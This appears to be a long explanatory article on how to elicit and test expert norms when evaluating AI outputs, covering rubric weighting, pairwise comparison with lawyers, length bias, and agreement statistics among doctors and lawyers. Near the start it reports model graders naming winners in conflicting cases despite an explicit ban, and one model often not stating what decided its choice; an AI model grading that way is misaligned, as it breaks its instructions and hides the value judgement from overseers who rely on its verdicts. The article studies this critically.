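| **Score** | | | **A wins, 0.70 to 0.30** | **B wins, 0.70 to 0.30** |

The rubric allows both sets of weights, so it doesn't determine a winner. More generally, let xₖ be A's result minus B's on criterion k, and let wₖ be that criterion's weight. A's score minus B's is then Σ wₖxₖ. Pan and colleagues calculate the smallest and largest values of this sum under all the weights that the rubric allows. If both values are positive, A wins, and if both are negative, B wins. Otherwise the rubric doesn't support a verdict, and any judge that gives one has added a value judgement. Pan and colleagues call this "silent value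 completion" when the judge doesn't declare what it has added.

They then tested whether model graders do this. Six open-weight models, with step-by-step reasoning switched off where possible, received the exact result on each of five criteria, so they didn't have to read any responses. The instructions allowed them to name a winner only if one response was better on at least one criterion and worse on none, and explicitly banned weights, priorities and majority voting. All six models handled every easy case correctly. But on 1,345 pairs where the criteria conflicted, they named a winner in 9% to 81% of them. When a model chose the same response whichever order it saw the pair in, that response had always won on more criteria.

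In a similar test, models that reasoned before answering broke the rule in only 2 of 9,720 judgements. However, reasoning can't supply a trade-off that the rubric omits. When GPT-6.1-sol, the strongest model in the study, read actual responses without any rule for conflicts, it named a winner in 176 of 400 judgements of conflicting pairs. In 119 of these, it didn't state what had decided the choice. With the explicit rule, it named no winners. The output format also changed between the two conditions, so the rule may not explain the whole difference. The responses answered simple tasks such as sums and unit conversions, so these results don't show how often criteria conflict in medicine or law.

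Points formally remove this problem by fixing how much each criterion counts. But an expert who assigns 5 points to one criterion and 2 to another may not realise that she is deciding how to settle conflicts between them. Adding up unweighted scores also settles conflicts, because it counts every criterion equally. In the Dutch study of discharge summaries, the models' conciseness roughly made up for their lower completeness only because the total weighted the two equally.

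Practitioners can settle a conflict between criteria without agreeing on exact point values. Suppose two legal memos are equal except that memo A has a clear summary and memo B includes the deadline. B's score minus A's is the weight of the deadline minus the weight of the summary, so the ranking depends only on which weight is larger. If lawyers agree that the deadline matters more than the summary, B scores higher.

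Pan and colleagues tested partial agreements like this on 30,425 comparisons in which people had judged two AI systems on four qualities and picked an overall winner. The strict rule, under which the winner can't be worse on any quality, settled 78.0% of them. Letting each quality count for anywhere between 20% and 40% of the total settled another 2.5%, because any three qualities then always outweigh the fourth (3 × 20% is more than 40%). These extra verdicts contradicted the person's own choice in 3.9% of cases, compared with 0.9% under the strict rule.

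In another version, the quality that included safety could carry up to 55% of the weight. The other three might then total only 45%, so the method gave no verdict when safety alone disagreed with them. An evaluator could protect a norm such as "names every pending test" in the same way and send the undecided cases to a doctor. A norm that nothing can outweigh, such as the ban on invented cases, needs a separate rule, because any system that adds up weighted points lets a document make up for a fault by scoring well elsewhere.

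A rule for conflicts also doesn't help if graders disagree about the individual criteria. Pan and colleagues examined 2,707 comparisons in which the strict rule picked a winner from a person's scores on separate criteria. That winner differed from the person's overall choice in only 0.6% of cases. When they replaced the person's scores with the average of three other people's, the figure rose to 28.8%.

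### A more formal process

Engineers who build robots have a stricter way of writing norms down. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, set out a process with five stages:

1. Developers list what the system can perceive and do. A camera, for example, raises questions about privacy.
2. Lawyers, ethicists, users and others elicit the rules. They start from a principle such as autonomy, choose something observable to stand in for it, such as the user's assent, and write rules about that.
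3. Software checks the rules for conflicts, redundancy, gaps and excessive strictness.
4. Developers build the rules into the system's training data and into limits on what it can do.
5. They verify that the design obeys the rules.

If a stage fails and the developers can't fix the problem by going back, they don't deploy the system.

Every rule has the form "when this happens, then do that", with an optional time limit and optional exceptions that begin with "unless". The running example is a robot that helps a person with mild impairments at home. Under one rule, when the smoke alarm sounds, the robot must call for emergency support within two minutes. Under another, when the person is on the floor, it must call within four minutes, unless the person doesn't assent, in which case it must not call for four minutes. (Elsewhere in the paper, the ban lasts three minutes.)

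The two rules can conflict, even though each looks reasonable. Suppose the person falls and refuses help, and the smoke alarm sounds thirty seconds later. One rule then requires the robot to call within two minutes, while the other bans it from calling. Calinescu and colleagues resolve this by shortening the ban to one minute.

The second rule has a worse fault. Because an unconscious person can't assent, the rule as written forbids the robot from calling for help when a person needs it most. Any nurse would know that the rule doesn't mean this, and probably wouldn't think to say so. The repaired rule bans the call only if the person is responsive and doesn't assent, so the robot also needs a way to check for a response.

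The software can find this fault only if someone has specified that the robot must be able to help an unresponsive person. The formal check therefore catches contradictions between stated norms but still depends on elicitation for the rest. Exceptions are also easy to lose after they have been added. When Calinescu and colleagues later describe how the robot would apply the repaired rule, they write that it prevents the call unless the person assents or a more urgent rule applies, which again leaves out the unconscious person.

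Calinescu and colleagues propose the process with a worked example, but they don't compare it with ordinary drafting by experts. A rubric for memos doesn't need most of the software, but an evaluator can borrow the "when... then... unless" format and check pairs of rules by hand.

For the employment memo, one rule might be "when the client can still file a claim, then state the deadline". Another might be "when the partner asks a specific question, then answer only that question". The partner asked only whether the claim was strong, so the two rules conflict, and an associate who followed the second would leave out the deadline. The evaluator can ask the partner to resolve the conflict, and the partner will probably add "unless the client could lose her claim by waiting" to the second rule.

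## Judging whole outputs by comparison instead of by criteria

A law partner may be unable to say what makes a letter to the other side tactful, but she can probably say which of two letters she would rather send. Some researchers think that experts can often recognise good work without being able to list what makes it good, and that evaluators should therefore rely on comparative judgement instead of rubrics.

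### Where the idea comes from

The psychologist Louis Thurstone set out the theory behind this method in 1927. He argued that people are more consistent when they choose which of two things has more of some quality than when they score one thing on its own. In one study, he had students read pairs of crimes and say which was more serious. He could then place all the crimes on one scale from how often students chose each, without anyone having to define seriousness.

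Royce Sadler, an Australian education researcher, argued against rubrics. A teacher who marks essays against fixed criteria often finds that the total doesn't match her opinion of the whole essay, and Sadler thought the criteria were often at fault. In 1989 he described "latent" criteria, which a teacher doesn't consciously think about until a piece of work violates them.

Alastair Pollitt, a British exam researcher, developed a practical way of marking by comparison. In the version he described in 2012, software uses earlier judgements to pair work of similar quality, because comparing a brilliant essay with a dreadful one provides little information. Pollitt reported very high reliability. But Tom Bramley of the exam organisation Cambridge Assessment later showed in simulations that choosing pairs this way inflates the reliability figures, which can seem acceptable even if judges choose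 at random.

### Turning choices into scores

Evaluators usually convert choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each output a strength, θ. The probability that a judge prefers output A to output B is

P(A beats B) = exp(θ_A) ÷ (exp(θ_A) + exp(θ_B))

Two outputs of equal strength each win half the time. Software finds the strengths that make the judges' actual choices most likely, and by convention the strengths add up to zero.

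Suppose fifteen lawyers compare three memos, two at a time.

| Pair | Lawyers' choices | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 10 to 5 for A | 2 to 1 |
| B and C | 10 to 5 for B | 2 to 1 |
| A and C | 12 to 3 for A | 4 to 1 |

Strengths of 0.69 for A, 0 for B and −0.69 for C fit these choices. Since exp(0.69) is about 2, exp(0) is 1 and exp(−0.69) is about 0.5, A should beat B with probability 2 ÷ (2 + 1), or 67%, and C with probability 2 ÷ (2 + 0.5), or 80%.

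If nobody had compared A with C, the model would have predicted the result by multiplying the odds from the other two rows (2 × 2 = 4). Lawyers can therefore skip many comparisons, which is useful because twenty memos make 190 pairs.

The model assumes that quality lies on a single scale. Suppose instead that lawyers prefer memo A to B for its accuracy, B to C for its clarity and C to A for its strategy, each time by 10 to 5. The model then gives all three memos a strength of zero. An evaluator who sees only these scores will think the memos are equally good, although the lawyers had a clear preference in every pair.

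### A direct test with practising lawyers

*JudgmentBench* (2026), by researchers at Stanford, the data company Snorkel AI and the legal AI company Harvey, compares the two methods directly. It uses 30 tasks from Harvey's benchmark, such as revising an indemnification clause in the client's favour or drafting questions for a first client interview. Each task came with a rubric of 2 to 26 criteria, written by legal experts and reviewed by other legal experts.

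To find out which method works better, the researchers needed outputs whose order of quality they already knew. For each task, they had Claude Opus 4.6 write 50 versions at each of three levels, prompting it to be "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" in analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, judgement and nuance.

The 51 lawyers had a median of ten years' experience. Eleven worked at two large American firms, and Snorkel AI recruited the rest. For each task, a lawyer received one output from each level and either scored all three with the rubric or chose the better output in each of the three pairs, with no ties allowed. Lawyers alternated between the two methods from task to task. They produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 pairwise choices.

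| Measure | Comparison | Rubrics | Pure chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 | 0 |
| Share of pairs in the intended order | 66.9% | 54.2% | 50% |
| Median time per judgement | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes | |

The first row overstates the difference for any one lawyer, because the researchers pooled all the judgements on a task before calculating the rank correlation. About 17 lawyers compared each pair of levels. If each of them independently picks the intended winner 67% of the time, the majority will be right about 93% of the time. So a group of lawyers can recover the order well even though each lawyer departs from it in a third of comparisons. The researchers make the same point, and suggest the second row as the guide for anyone who wants to rank a few outputs once.

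Rank correlation is also coarse with only three outputs per task. Leaving ties aside, it can take only four values: 1, 0.5, −0.5 and −1. Swapping two neighbouring levels lowers a perfect score from 1 to 0.5. The number of tasks in which a method put two levels in the right order is easier to interpret. Pooled comparisons put good above intermediate in 28 of 30 tasks and excellent above good in 25. Rubrics did so in 18 and 16 tasks, close to the 15 expected by chance.

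The rubrics did badly mainly because they seldom separated the levels. When the researchers compared outputs from two levels on a single criterion, about three-quarters of the comparisons were ties. Removing the rubrics' penalties made little difference to the lawyers' results. Comparison's success did not depend on any single lawyer, since the share of intended choices stayed between 66.1% and 67.5% whichever lawyer was left out. Eight model graders also did better with comparison than with rubrics.

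The time savings may not hold for larger sets of outputs. Three outputs make only three pairs to compare, so there are no more comparisons than outputs to score. But a 2019 meta-analysis by San Verhavert and colleagues found that each item needs to appear in roughly 10 to 14 comparisons for a reliability of 0.7. For twenty memos, that is about 120 comparisons, or almost four hours at the lawyers' median speed. Scoring each memo once with a rubric would take about an hour and a half, though a single score per memo might be less reliable, and writing the rubric also takes time.

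### What the lawyers may have been choosing

The biggest reason to doubt the result is that the lawyers may have preferred longer outputs. The excellent outputs typically had about twice as many words as the intermediate ones. A judge who always picked the longer output would have matched the intended order in 99.3% of comparisons, far more often than the lawyers did.

The researchers tested this by having 12 of the lawyers judge 300 of their earlier pairs again, with the weaker output in each pair replaced by a new version at the same level that was longer than the excellent output. For example, if the excellent memo had 2,000 words and the weaker one had 1,000, the new version would have about 3,000. The lawyers had originally chosen the excellent output in 70.3% of these pairs, but they chose it in 43.7% after the switch.

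If being longer helps the excellent output exactly as much as being shorter hurts it, length would account for half the drop, (70.3 − 43.7) ÷ 2 = 13.3 percentage points. The lawyers' original preference for excellent outputs was 20.3 points above chance, so about two-thirds of it would be associated with length. The estimate for the remaining third is very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 6% to 57%.

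On the same assumption, lawyers would choose the excellent output 57% of the time if both outputs were equally long. That is not much better than the 54.2% for rubrics, though the two figures cover different sets of pairs. Nobody scored the lengthened outputs with rubrics, so we can't tell from the study whether comparison would still do better.

The researchers reply that length may be part of quality in law, because a careful memo covers more exceptions. The longer replacements may also have contained useful analysis that the originals lacked. Both points are fair. In the original comparisons, a bigger difference in length did not make lawyers more likely to choose the longer output, as we would expect if they were simply rewarding length. But the evidence no longer shows that lawyers were recognising subtle qualities that rubrics miss.

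In an earlier study, *It Cannot Be Right If It Was Written by AI* (2024), lawyers and law students similarly tended to prefer the longer version of a document acknowledging a debt. They also rated documents labelled as human work as more correct than those labelled as AI work, so evaluators should hide who or what wrote each output.

The intended order is also open to question. One attorney with more than 30 years' experience reviewed several methods for varying the quality of outputs and judged that this one realistically imitated the differences in junior lawyers' work. GPT-5.4 preferred excellent outputs to good ones in 69 of 100 pairs, and good to intermediate in 67. The researchers could have made the levels more distinct, but they didn't want comparison to be too easy. They considered using documents by human lawyers with different amounts of experience, but they would already have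 needed a way to measure quality to rank them.

This is a reasonable defence of a difficult choice, but the similar rubric scores may still have been correct, because an "intermediate" memo may contain everything a partner needs.

The rubrics come from a benchmark that Harvey compiled in 2024, when models were weaker, so newer models might pass most of the criteria whatever the quality level. The researchers found no sign of this in the lawyers' scores, which were spread across the whole range. They also examined 84 criteria from five of the rubrics and found that 80% concerned one of the six qualities, mostly completeness. They accept that better rubrics might have improved the results, and have released the data so others can try.

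All six qualities also rose and fell together, whereas a real memo may be thorough but unclear. When the researchers mixed the levels, GPT-5.4 still did better with comparison, but they didn't repeat this test with lawyers.

Lawyers with at least 20 years' experience chose the intended winner 55.7% of the time, compared with 74.6% for those with three years or less. This is the opposite of what we would expect if comparison draws on tacit knowledge from years of practice. However, the groups had only seven and three members, so the difference may be chance. Senior lawyers may also have less patience with long memos. The researchers note that an advantage for comparison at all levels of experience fits a simpler explanation, that comparing two documents is easier than scoring one.

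None of this tests whether people comparing whole outputs notice when one breaks an unwritten norm. A researcher could take a long, polished memo, delete the filing deadline, and pair it with a shorter, plainer memo that includes the deadline. The share of lawyers who pick the plainer memo would show whether they notice the omission even when the memo with the missing deadline is more polished.

### Professors who preferred AI answers to their colleagues'

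*Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders and colleagues, 2026) used comparison to judge AI systems against people. Julian Nyarko of Stanford worked on both this study and *JudgmentBench*, so the two are not fully independent.

Sixteen professors who teach contract law from the same casebook wrote questions like those students ask after class, and the researchers chose 40. One was why courts rarely award punitive damages for breach of contract. Each professor answered ten questions written by other people, and two Google systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, answered all 40. In 2,918 blind comparisons, the professors then picked which of two answers they would rather give to a student.

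Professors chose the AI answer over a colleague's in about 75% of cases, and each professor chose the AI answers at least 56% of the time. The professors' own answers won between 3% and about half of their comparisons with AI, depending on who wrote them.

The instructions told the professors to spend no more than three minutes on each answer and to avoid research, as if a student had stopped them after class. The result shows that AI wrote better quick answers than these professors did under those conditions, but not that it understands contract law better. Only 16 of the 60 professors who had recently used the casebook took part, and professors at top-ranked schools were overrepresented.

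Length was again the strongest predictor of which answer won, even though the researchers had told the AI systems to stay within the usual length of the professors' answers. But a statistical model based on length and six style features predicted fewer AI wins than there were, so these features don't fully explain the preference for the AI answers. Salinas and colleagues think content plausibly explains some of the rest.

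The researchers also argue that the professors shared a professional standard because they agreed with one another more often than a calculated minimum. This argument fails because their formula for the minimum is wrong. If four judges split two against two, two of the six possible pairs agree, but the formula gives a minimum of zero. It therefore counts an even split, but not a unanimous vote, as more agreement than necessary.

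If each judge chose at random, with a 76% chance of picking Gemini's answer (its actual success rate), two judges would agree about 64% of the time (0.76² + 0.24²). That is a better baseline. The professors agreed about 77% of the time on policy questions, but only about 65% on hypothetical cases and on explanations of doctrine. Professors were also more likely to choose a colleague's answer if that colleague had done well with the other judges, which is stronger evidence for a shared standard.

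A study in medicine found a similar result. In 2023, John Ayers and colleagues had health professionals compare ChatGPT's and physicians' answers to 195 patient questions from a Reddit forum. The health professionals preferred ChatGPT's answers in 79% of evaluations. ChatGPT's answers were about four times as long as those of the physicians, who were volunteering their time online.

### Why the better memo may still be unacceptable

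Bradley–Terry strengths measure only differences between outputs. Adding 5 to the strength of every memo leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged. Memo A could therefore rank first even if all three memos omitted the filing deadline.

The scores also don't show which norm an output broke. A developer who learns that memo C lost 22 of its 30 comparisons can't tell whether the problem was its legal research, structure or tone. With a rubric, she could see that it failed the criterion on deadlines.

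Evaluators can partly solve the first problem by asking several partners to agree on a memo that is only just good enough to send, then including it in the comparisons as an anchor. A new memo that usually beats the anchor is probably acceptable. But a beautifully written memo might beat it despite omitting the deadline, especially if the judges are reading quickly.

Asking a separate question about each output is safer than relying on comparison alone. The contract professors could flag either or both answers as harmful to a student's learning. They flagged 3.5% of AI answers and 12.1% of professors' answers, and for one professor the figure was almost 40%. A law partner could choose the better memo and then say whether she would send it, though she may still not notice a missing deadline unless she has the file.

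### Asking for the reason behind each choice

Comparison can also help evaluators write criteria, provided they ask raters to explain their choices. Both legal studies offered an optional comment box, but Salinas and colleagues asked the professors to use it sparingly to save time. An evaluator looking for unwritten norms should accept fewer comparisons to get more explanations.

The judge chooses an output and points to the passage she based her choice on. Someone else then turns her reason into a criterion. These examples are invented.

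| Outputs | The judge's reason for her choice | Possible criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Two letters to a former employer's lawyer | "The other one calls their client a liar. They'd never settle after that." | Disputes the employer's account without accusing anyone of lying |
| Two memos on a dismissal claim | "This one tells me what to do on Monday." | Recommends a next step and who should take it |
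| Two discharge summaries | "I can see what changed without reading the whole admission." | Lists new, stopped and altered medicines separately |

The first row shows part of what the partner means by tact, which she might never have mentioned if the evaluator had asked her to define the word.

Her stated reason may not be the real one, as in an interview, especially if length influenced her without her noticing. To check, the evaluator can remove the accusation from the losing letter and see whether another partner still prefers the winning one.

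The psychologist George Kelly introduced a related technique, the repertory grid, in 1955. The interviewer shows three items and asks how two of them are alike but different from the third. A doctor who sees three discharge summaries might reply that two were written for the family doctor and the third for the hospital's own records. This gives the evaluator a quality to ask about without requiring the doctor to say which summary was best.

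Language models can also propose the reasons. *JudgmentBench* cites several attempts to derive rubrics from preferences, including a 2025 method by MohammadHossein Rezaei and colleagues that draws new criteria from pairs of outputs during a model's training. This is much cheaper than asking lawyers, but the model's reasons are only guesses at why a lawyer preferred one memo to another. If the preferred memo is also longer, "covers more issues" will look like a good explanation even if the lawyer didn't care about coverage.

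*JudgmentBench* suggests combining the two methods by having lawyers consult a rubric while they compare outputs. A criterion on deadlines, for example, would remind them to look for the date in each memo before they favored the better-written one. But they might then stop looking for anything that isn't in the rubric.

An evaluator can test her criteria, however she got them, on comparisons she didn't use to write them. Suppose lawyers pick the better memo in each of 100 new pairs, and their pick has the higher rubric score in 80. The evaluator then reads the lawyers' reasons for their choices in the other 20. Some of those choices will be mistakes or matters of taste, and others will show that the rubric is missing a criterion or gives too many points to an existing one. If lawyers consistently agree on a choice that no criterion can explain, she should keep using comparison for that part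 of the work.

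## When practitioners disagree about a norm

An evaluator who elicits a norm assumes that practitioners share one. Suppose two hospital doctors grade a discharge summary that doesn't mention a pending vitamin D test. One fails the summary because she thinks it should name every pending test. The other passes it because the test result is unlikely to change the patient's treatment soon.

If doctors in general split this way, there is no single norm to elicit, and a criterion that takes one side will misrepresent many of them. But the two doctors may have read a vague criterion differently, or one of them may have been tired. The evaluator needs to know why they disagreed before changing the criterion.

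### Measuring agreement

Percentage agreement is the share of items to which two graders give the same mark. It flatters graders who have few marks to choose from, because they will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 when graders always agree and 0 when they agree as often as they would by chance. In *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail* (2026), legally trained annotators decided whether passages from French court decisions relied on a legal provision without citing it. The two main annotators agreed on 66.6% of passages. They would have agreed on about 50% by chance, so kappa was (0.666 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50), or only 0.33.

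*LAMUS* (2026), a collection of annotated American court decisions, reproduces the 1977 labels that researchers often use to describe kappa. A kappa of 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" and anything higher is "almost perfect". These labels are only conventions. "Substantial" agreement may be enough for sorting cases by topic but too little for deciding whether a summary is safe to send.

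Kappa can be low despite high agreement when nearly all the marks are the same. Suppose two doctors grade 100 summaries and each fails five, with no summary failed by both. They agree on 90 summaries. Chance agreement is 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5%, so kappa is slightly below zero. Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently, gives 0.89 for the same marks. *LP-Eval* (Xu, Lindholm and colleagues, 2026) uses AC1 for this reason and reports a value of 0.96 for two annotators who graded language models' statements of EU law, nearly all of which met the formal requirements.

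Both statistics are correct, but they measure different things. AC1 reflects how seldom the two doctors disagree, yet they never both rated the same summary as bad. An evaluator who mainly wants to catch bad summaries should therefore check separately how often graders agree on the failures.

AC2, a related statistic for rating scales, can count scores that are close but not identical as partial agreement. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), AC2 never fell below 0.93, although the two annotators gave exactly the same score only 64.3% of the time on one quality.

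Another approach divides the variation in marks by source, such as who did the grading. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share that comes from real differences between the outputs. If the ICC is 0.27, then 27% of the variation comes from the outputs and the rest from the graders and chance.

When several people grade the same output as a pass or a fail, the share of pairs of graders who disagree is

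2pf ÷ (n(n − 1))

where p graders pass it, f graders fail it and n is the total. With three passes and two fails, this is (2 × 3 × 2) ÷ (5 × 4) = 0.6. Five graders make ten pairs, and in six of them one grader passed the output and the other failed it. With only two graders, the result is always 0 or 1.

### Physicians' disagreements in HealthBench

In February 2026, Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 HealthBench judgements by 186 physicians. The judgements covered 29,511 cases, each pairing one chatbot response with one criterion. Physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. They passed the response in 77% of judgements, so chance agreement would be about 65%, and kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, works out at roughly 0.36.

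The physician's identity explained 2.4% of the variation in marks, and the criterion explained 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% came from the particular case and chance.

The 2.4% means that few physicians were consistently strict or lenient. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven outliers, the disagreement rate fell by only 0.06 percentage points. But physicians could still hold different norms, because a doctor who is strict about emergencies and relaxed about tone may pass as many responses as a colleague with the opposite priorities. When the analysis allowed physicians to treat particular criteria differently, the share attributed to the criterion alone fell by half, which suggests that some physicians did treat them differently.

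Some of the 81.8% reflects real differences between responses, not disagreement between graders, because some responses meet a criterion and others don't. The published figures allow a rough estimate of how much. For pass/fail marks, the variance within a case is half the rate at which two graders disagree. Here that variance is about 0.11 and the total variance is 0.18, so disagreement accounts for about 60% of all the variation. Real differences between responses therefore make up roughly a quarter of the 81.8%.

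The data also don't show whether a disagreement reflects a firm difference of opinion or a grade that a physician would change the next day, because no physician graded the same case twice. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists re-examined breast biopsies with atypical cells and repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

Physicians had separately classified some of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained, which allowed a comparison of disagreement rates across 8,526 cases.

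| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases with disagreement | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.2% | 1 (baseline) |
| Real medical uncertainty only | 13.4% | 1.01 |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% | 2.55 |

The odds ratio is the odds of disagreement divided by the odds in the first row, which were 13.2 to 86.8. When context was missing or the wording was ambiguous, the odds were 28 to 72, about 2.55 times as high.

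This supports giving graders more detailed cases and counts against the idea that physicians disagree mainly because medicine is uncertain. Physicians who would choose different treatments can still agree that a response should say the evidence is unclear.

However, nobody added the missing facts and measured disagreement again, so the missing facts may not have caused the disagreement. The classification concerned the conversations, so it doesn't show whether clearer criteria would reduce disagreement. It also explained only 3.4% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed.

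Another limit is that 94.1% of cases had exactly two graders. If the profession is evenly split on a case, two physicians will still agree half the time. A disagreement rate of about 22.5% could arise if physicians were evenly split on 45% of cases and all agreed on the rest (0.45 × 0.5). It could also arise if 13% of physicians dissented on every case (2 × 0.87 × 0.13). An evaluator would face thousands of real controversies in the first situation and hardly any in the second. To tell them apart, researchers would need perhaps ten graders per case, even if that meant they could afford only a few hundred cases.

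### Agreement among lawyers

Lawyers don't agree much better. Nagl (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of ways to grade open-ended legal answers, collects these figures:

| Graders and task | Agreement |
|---|---|
| 17 American law professors, student essays, no scoring guide (1968) | ICC 0.58 |
| Three German reviewers, case solutions | ICC 0.63 |
| American attorneys, yes/no criteria for legal research | Kappa 0.64 |
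| Three experts, answers to Swiss law exams | Weighted kappa 0.49 |
| Attorneys using rubrics in *JudgmentBench* | 0.44 |
| Three Thai examiners, bar exam essays | Krippendorff's alpha 0.36 |

Krippendorff's alpha is similar to kappa but works for any number of graders. The figures come from different statistics and tasks, so ranking them is not very informative. Still, none is high enough to justify treating one lawyer's grade as the profession's judgment.

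Graders disagree less when they have a scoring guide. In a German comparison that Nagl describes, one group of graders marked a mock exam without a point scheme, and their marks spread over 5.25 points on an 18-point scale. A second group had a point scheme, and their marks spread over 2.94 points.

Averaging also makes grades steadier. The mean of all 17 professors' grades had a reliability of 0.96, so another 17 professors like them would probably have produced nearly the same averages. But a steady average doesn't show that the professors shared a norm. If nine reward a cautious answer and eight reward a bold one, the average will be steady and will hide the split.

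### Four sources of disagreement

The doctors who disagreed about the vitamin D test could have done so for at least four reasons, and each needs a different remedy.

| Source | What happened | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| An unclear criterion | The criterion says "handles pending tests appropriately", and one doctor accepts a general reminder to check for results | Rewrite the criterion |
| Missing facts | Nobody told the doctors why the team ordered the test, so one assumed a routine check and the other a bone disease | Add the facts |
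| A real difference | One doctor's hospital lists every pending test, and the other's lists only those that could change treatment | Keep both norms and record who holds each |
| A careless grader | The summary does mention the test on page two, and one doctor missed it | Have her grade it again, and retrain her if it keeps happening |

The evaluator can often find the reason by asking each doctor which words decided her mark and what would have changed it.

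Without that question, an evaluator can mistake an unclear criterion for a bad grader. The three Thai examiners in the table above graded 15 answers. According to *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), leaving out one examiner raises alpha to 0.76. An evaluator might conclude that this person needs retraining. But keeping all three examiners and leaving out three answers raises alpha to 0.73. Those answers depended on a point that the grading regulation did not cover. That examiner seems to have disagreed mainly on this point, and Nagl calls the minority reading defensible. The regulation needs another sentence to cover it, and the examiner may not need retraining.

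A criterion can also be less clear than it looks. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), four raters judged chatbots' replies to a user with delusions. Their agreement (alpha) was 0.76 on how far the chatbot had recognised the problem, but only 0.17 on whether it had made a referral. They may have differed over whether advice such as "talk to someone you trust" counts as a referral. More specific criteria can help. In *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025), two lawyers agreed strongly when the rubric followed the issues in each case.

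Researchers are sometimes too quick to attribute disagreement to real ambiguity. *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail* treats its 339 disputed passages as places where the law may be uncertain. But a third annotator answered "no" to 92.6% of them, and classified 43.4% as merely stating facts or a party's claims. A clearer rule for labeling such passages might have settled many of the disputes.

Missing facts matter in law as well as medicine, and the lawyers in Cheong's workshops complained about them. Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues (2023), in *From Dissonance to Insights*, asked two human rights lawyers to highlight the facts relevant to each alleged violation in 40 European cases. The lawyers' agreement, measured by kappa, averaged 0.24. It was 0.278 for allegations in the court's database and 0.086 for those the database left out, which were usually secondary. The lawyers had seen both kinds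 of allegation but said they needed to know which ones were central.

Yet the lawyers agreed more on cases that had split the judges (0.344) than on unanimous ones (0.218). Xu and colleagues suggest this may be because the law had settled since the judges voted. The HealthBench result was similar, in that disagreement was associated with missing information but not with expert controversy. With only two lawyers, the parallel is suggestive at best.

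### When practitioners hold different norms

The most detailed study of real disagreement between practitioners comes from psychiatry. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 chatbot replies to invented messages about mental health on eight qualities, including empathy, potential harm and clarity about the limits of AI. Although the psychiatrists had practised using the scales together for 90 minutes, the intraclass correlation (ICC), a measure of agreement between raters, ranged from only 0.087 to 0.295 for individual qualities. They disagreed most about replies to messages involving hallucinations and suicidal thoughts.

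Interviews suggested that the three psychiatrists had different priorities. The first asked first whether a reply could hurt someone, the second cared most about whether it would lead the person to seek help, and the third stressed cultural context. They differed most over how clearly a chatbot should state its limits. The first psychiatrist gave 170 replies a 4 out of 5 on this, and the third gave 163 of those replies a 2. Averaging a 4 and a 2 gives a 3, which neither psychiatrist thought was right.

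Jafari and colleagues conclude that better measurement could not remove these differences. That is plausible, but the study doesn't establish it. The third psychiatrist scored 92% of all replies as 2 on this quality, which could reflect a different reading of what a 2 means. The paper also describes its scales inconsistently, since 5 is the best score on every quality in its methods section, but a high harm score means more harm in its results. The third psychiatrist averaged over 4.7 for harm, so depending on the direction of the scale, they found the replies either almost harmless or extremely dangerous. Because each outlook belongs to one person, nobody can tell whether it represents a school of thought. Researchers could test this by recruiting several psychiatrists of each outlook and checking whether they agree with each other more than with the rest.

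If practitioners really do disagree, the evaluator can write two criteria, note who holds each norm, and report separate scores. Suppose a chatbot meets one group of psychiatrists' norm in 90% of conversations and another group's in 40%. A clinic can then check the score for the norm its own psychiatrists follow, which it couldn't learn from an average of 65%.

When jurisdictions differ, stating which rule applies is usually enough. A memo that gives a dismissed worker 300 days to file a federal discrimination charge is right in most American states, but in a few the limit is 180 days.

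Under German exam law, as Nagl explains, examiners may not mark a defensible, consistently argued answer wrong just because they prefer another, though they may give it fewer points if the argument is weak. When lawyers within one jurisdiction disagree on an open question, a criterion for a legal memo could similarly accept either side and award points for the reasoning.

A consistently strict grader may hold a different norm, since a careless one would be more likely to make scattered mistakes. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, one rater gave higher marks for recognition than the other three and agreed with them less. The evaluator should ask such a rater about her standard before retraining her, because otherwise she may learn to stop reporting it. To catch real carelessness, the evaluator can mix in discharge summaries whose correct marks are already known, as examiners do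 with scripts in high-stakes tests.

### A tool on which clinicians struggled to agree

Developing a rubric carefully doesn't guarantee agreement. *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)* (Cornelisse, Kousa and colleagues, October 2026) presents a ten-point tool for rating AI output in health care. Twenty-three experts, including physicians and pharmacists, refined it over three rounds. It covers qualities such as accuracy, safety and completeness. Clinicians rate each on a four-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", or mark it as not applicable.

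Fifteen clinicians rated 200 AI outputs, such as letters between doctors, and 50 replies by physicians on Reddit. Across the four tests, pairs of clinicians gave the same rating 30.8% to 53.4% of the time. When Cornelisse and colleagues merged the four possible ratings into "agree" and "disagree", pairs matched 59.3% to 79.6% of the time. They infer that much of the disagreement was about how strongly clinicians felt, rather than whether they approved.

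That is probably true in part, but merging categories also makes chance matches more common. Two people choosing at random match 25% of the time with four ratings and 50% with two. If both approve of 90% of outputs, they will match 82% of the time by chance. AC2 ranged from 0.49 to 0.80, but it counted close ratings as partial agreement.

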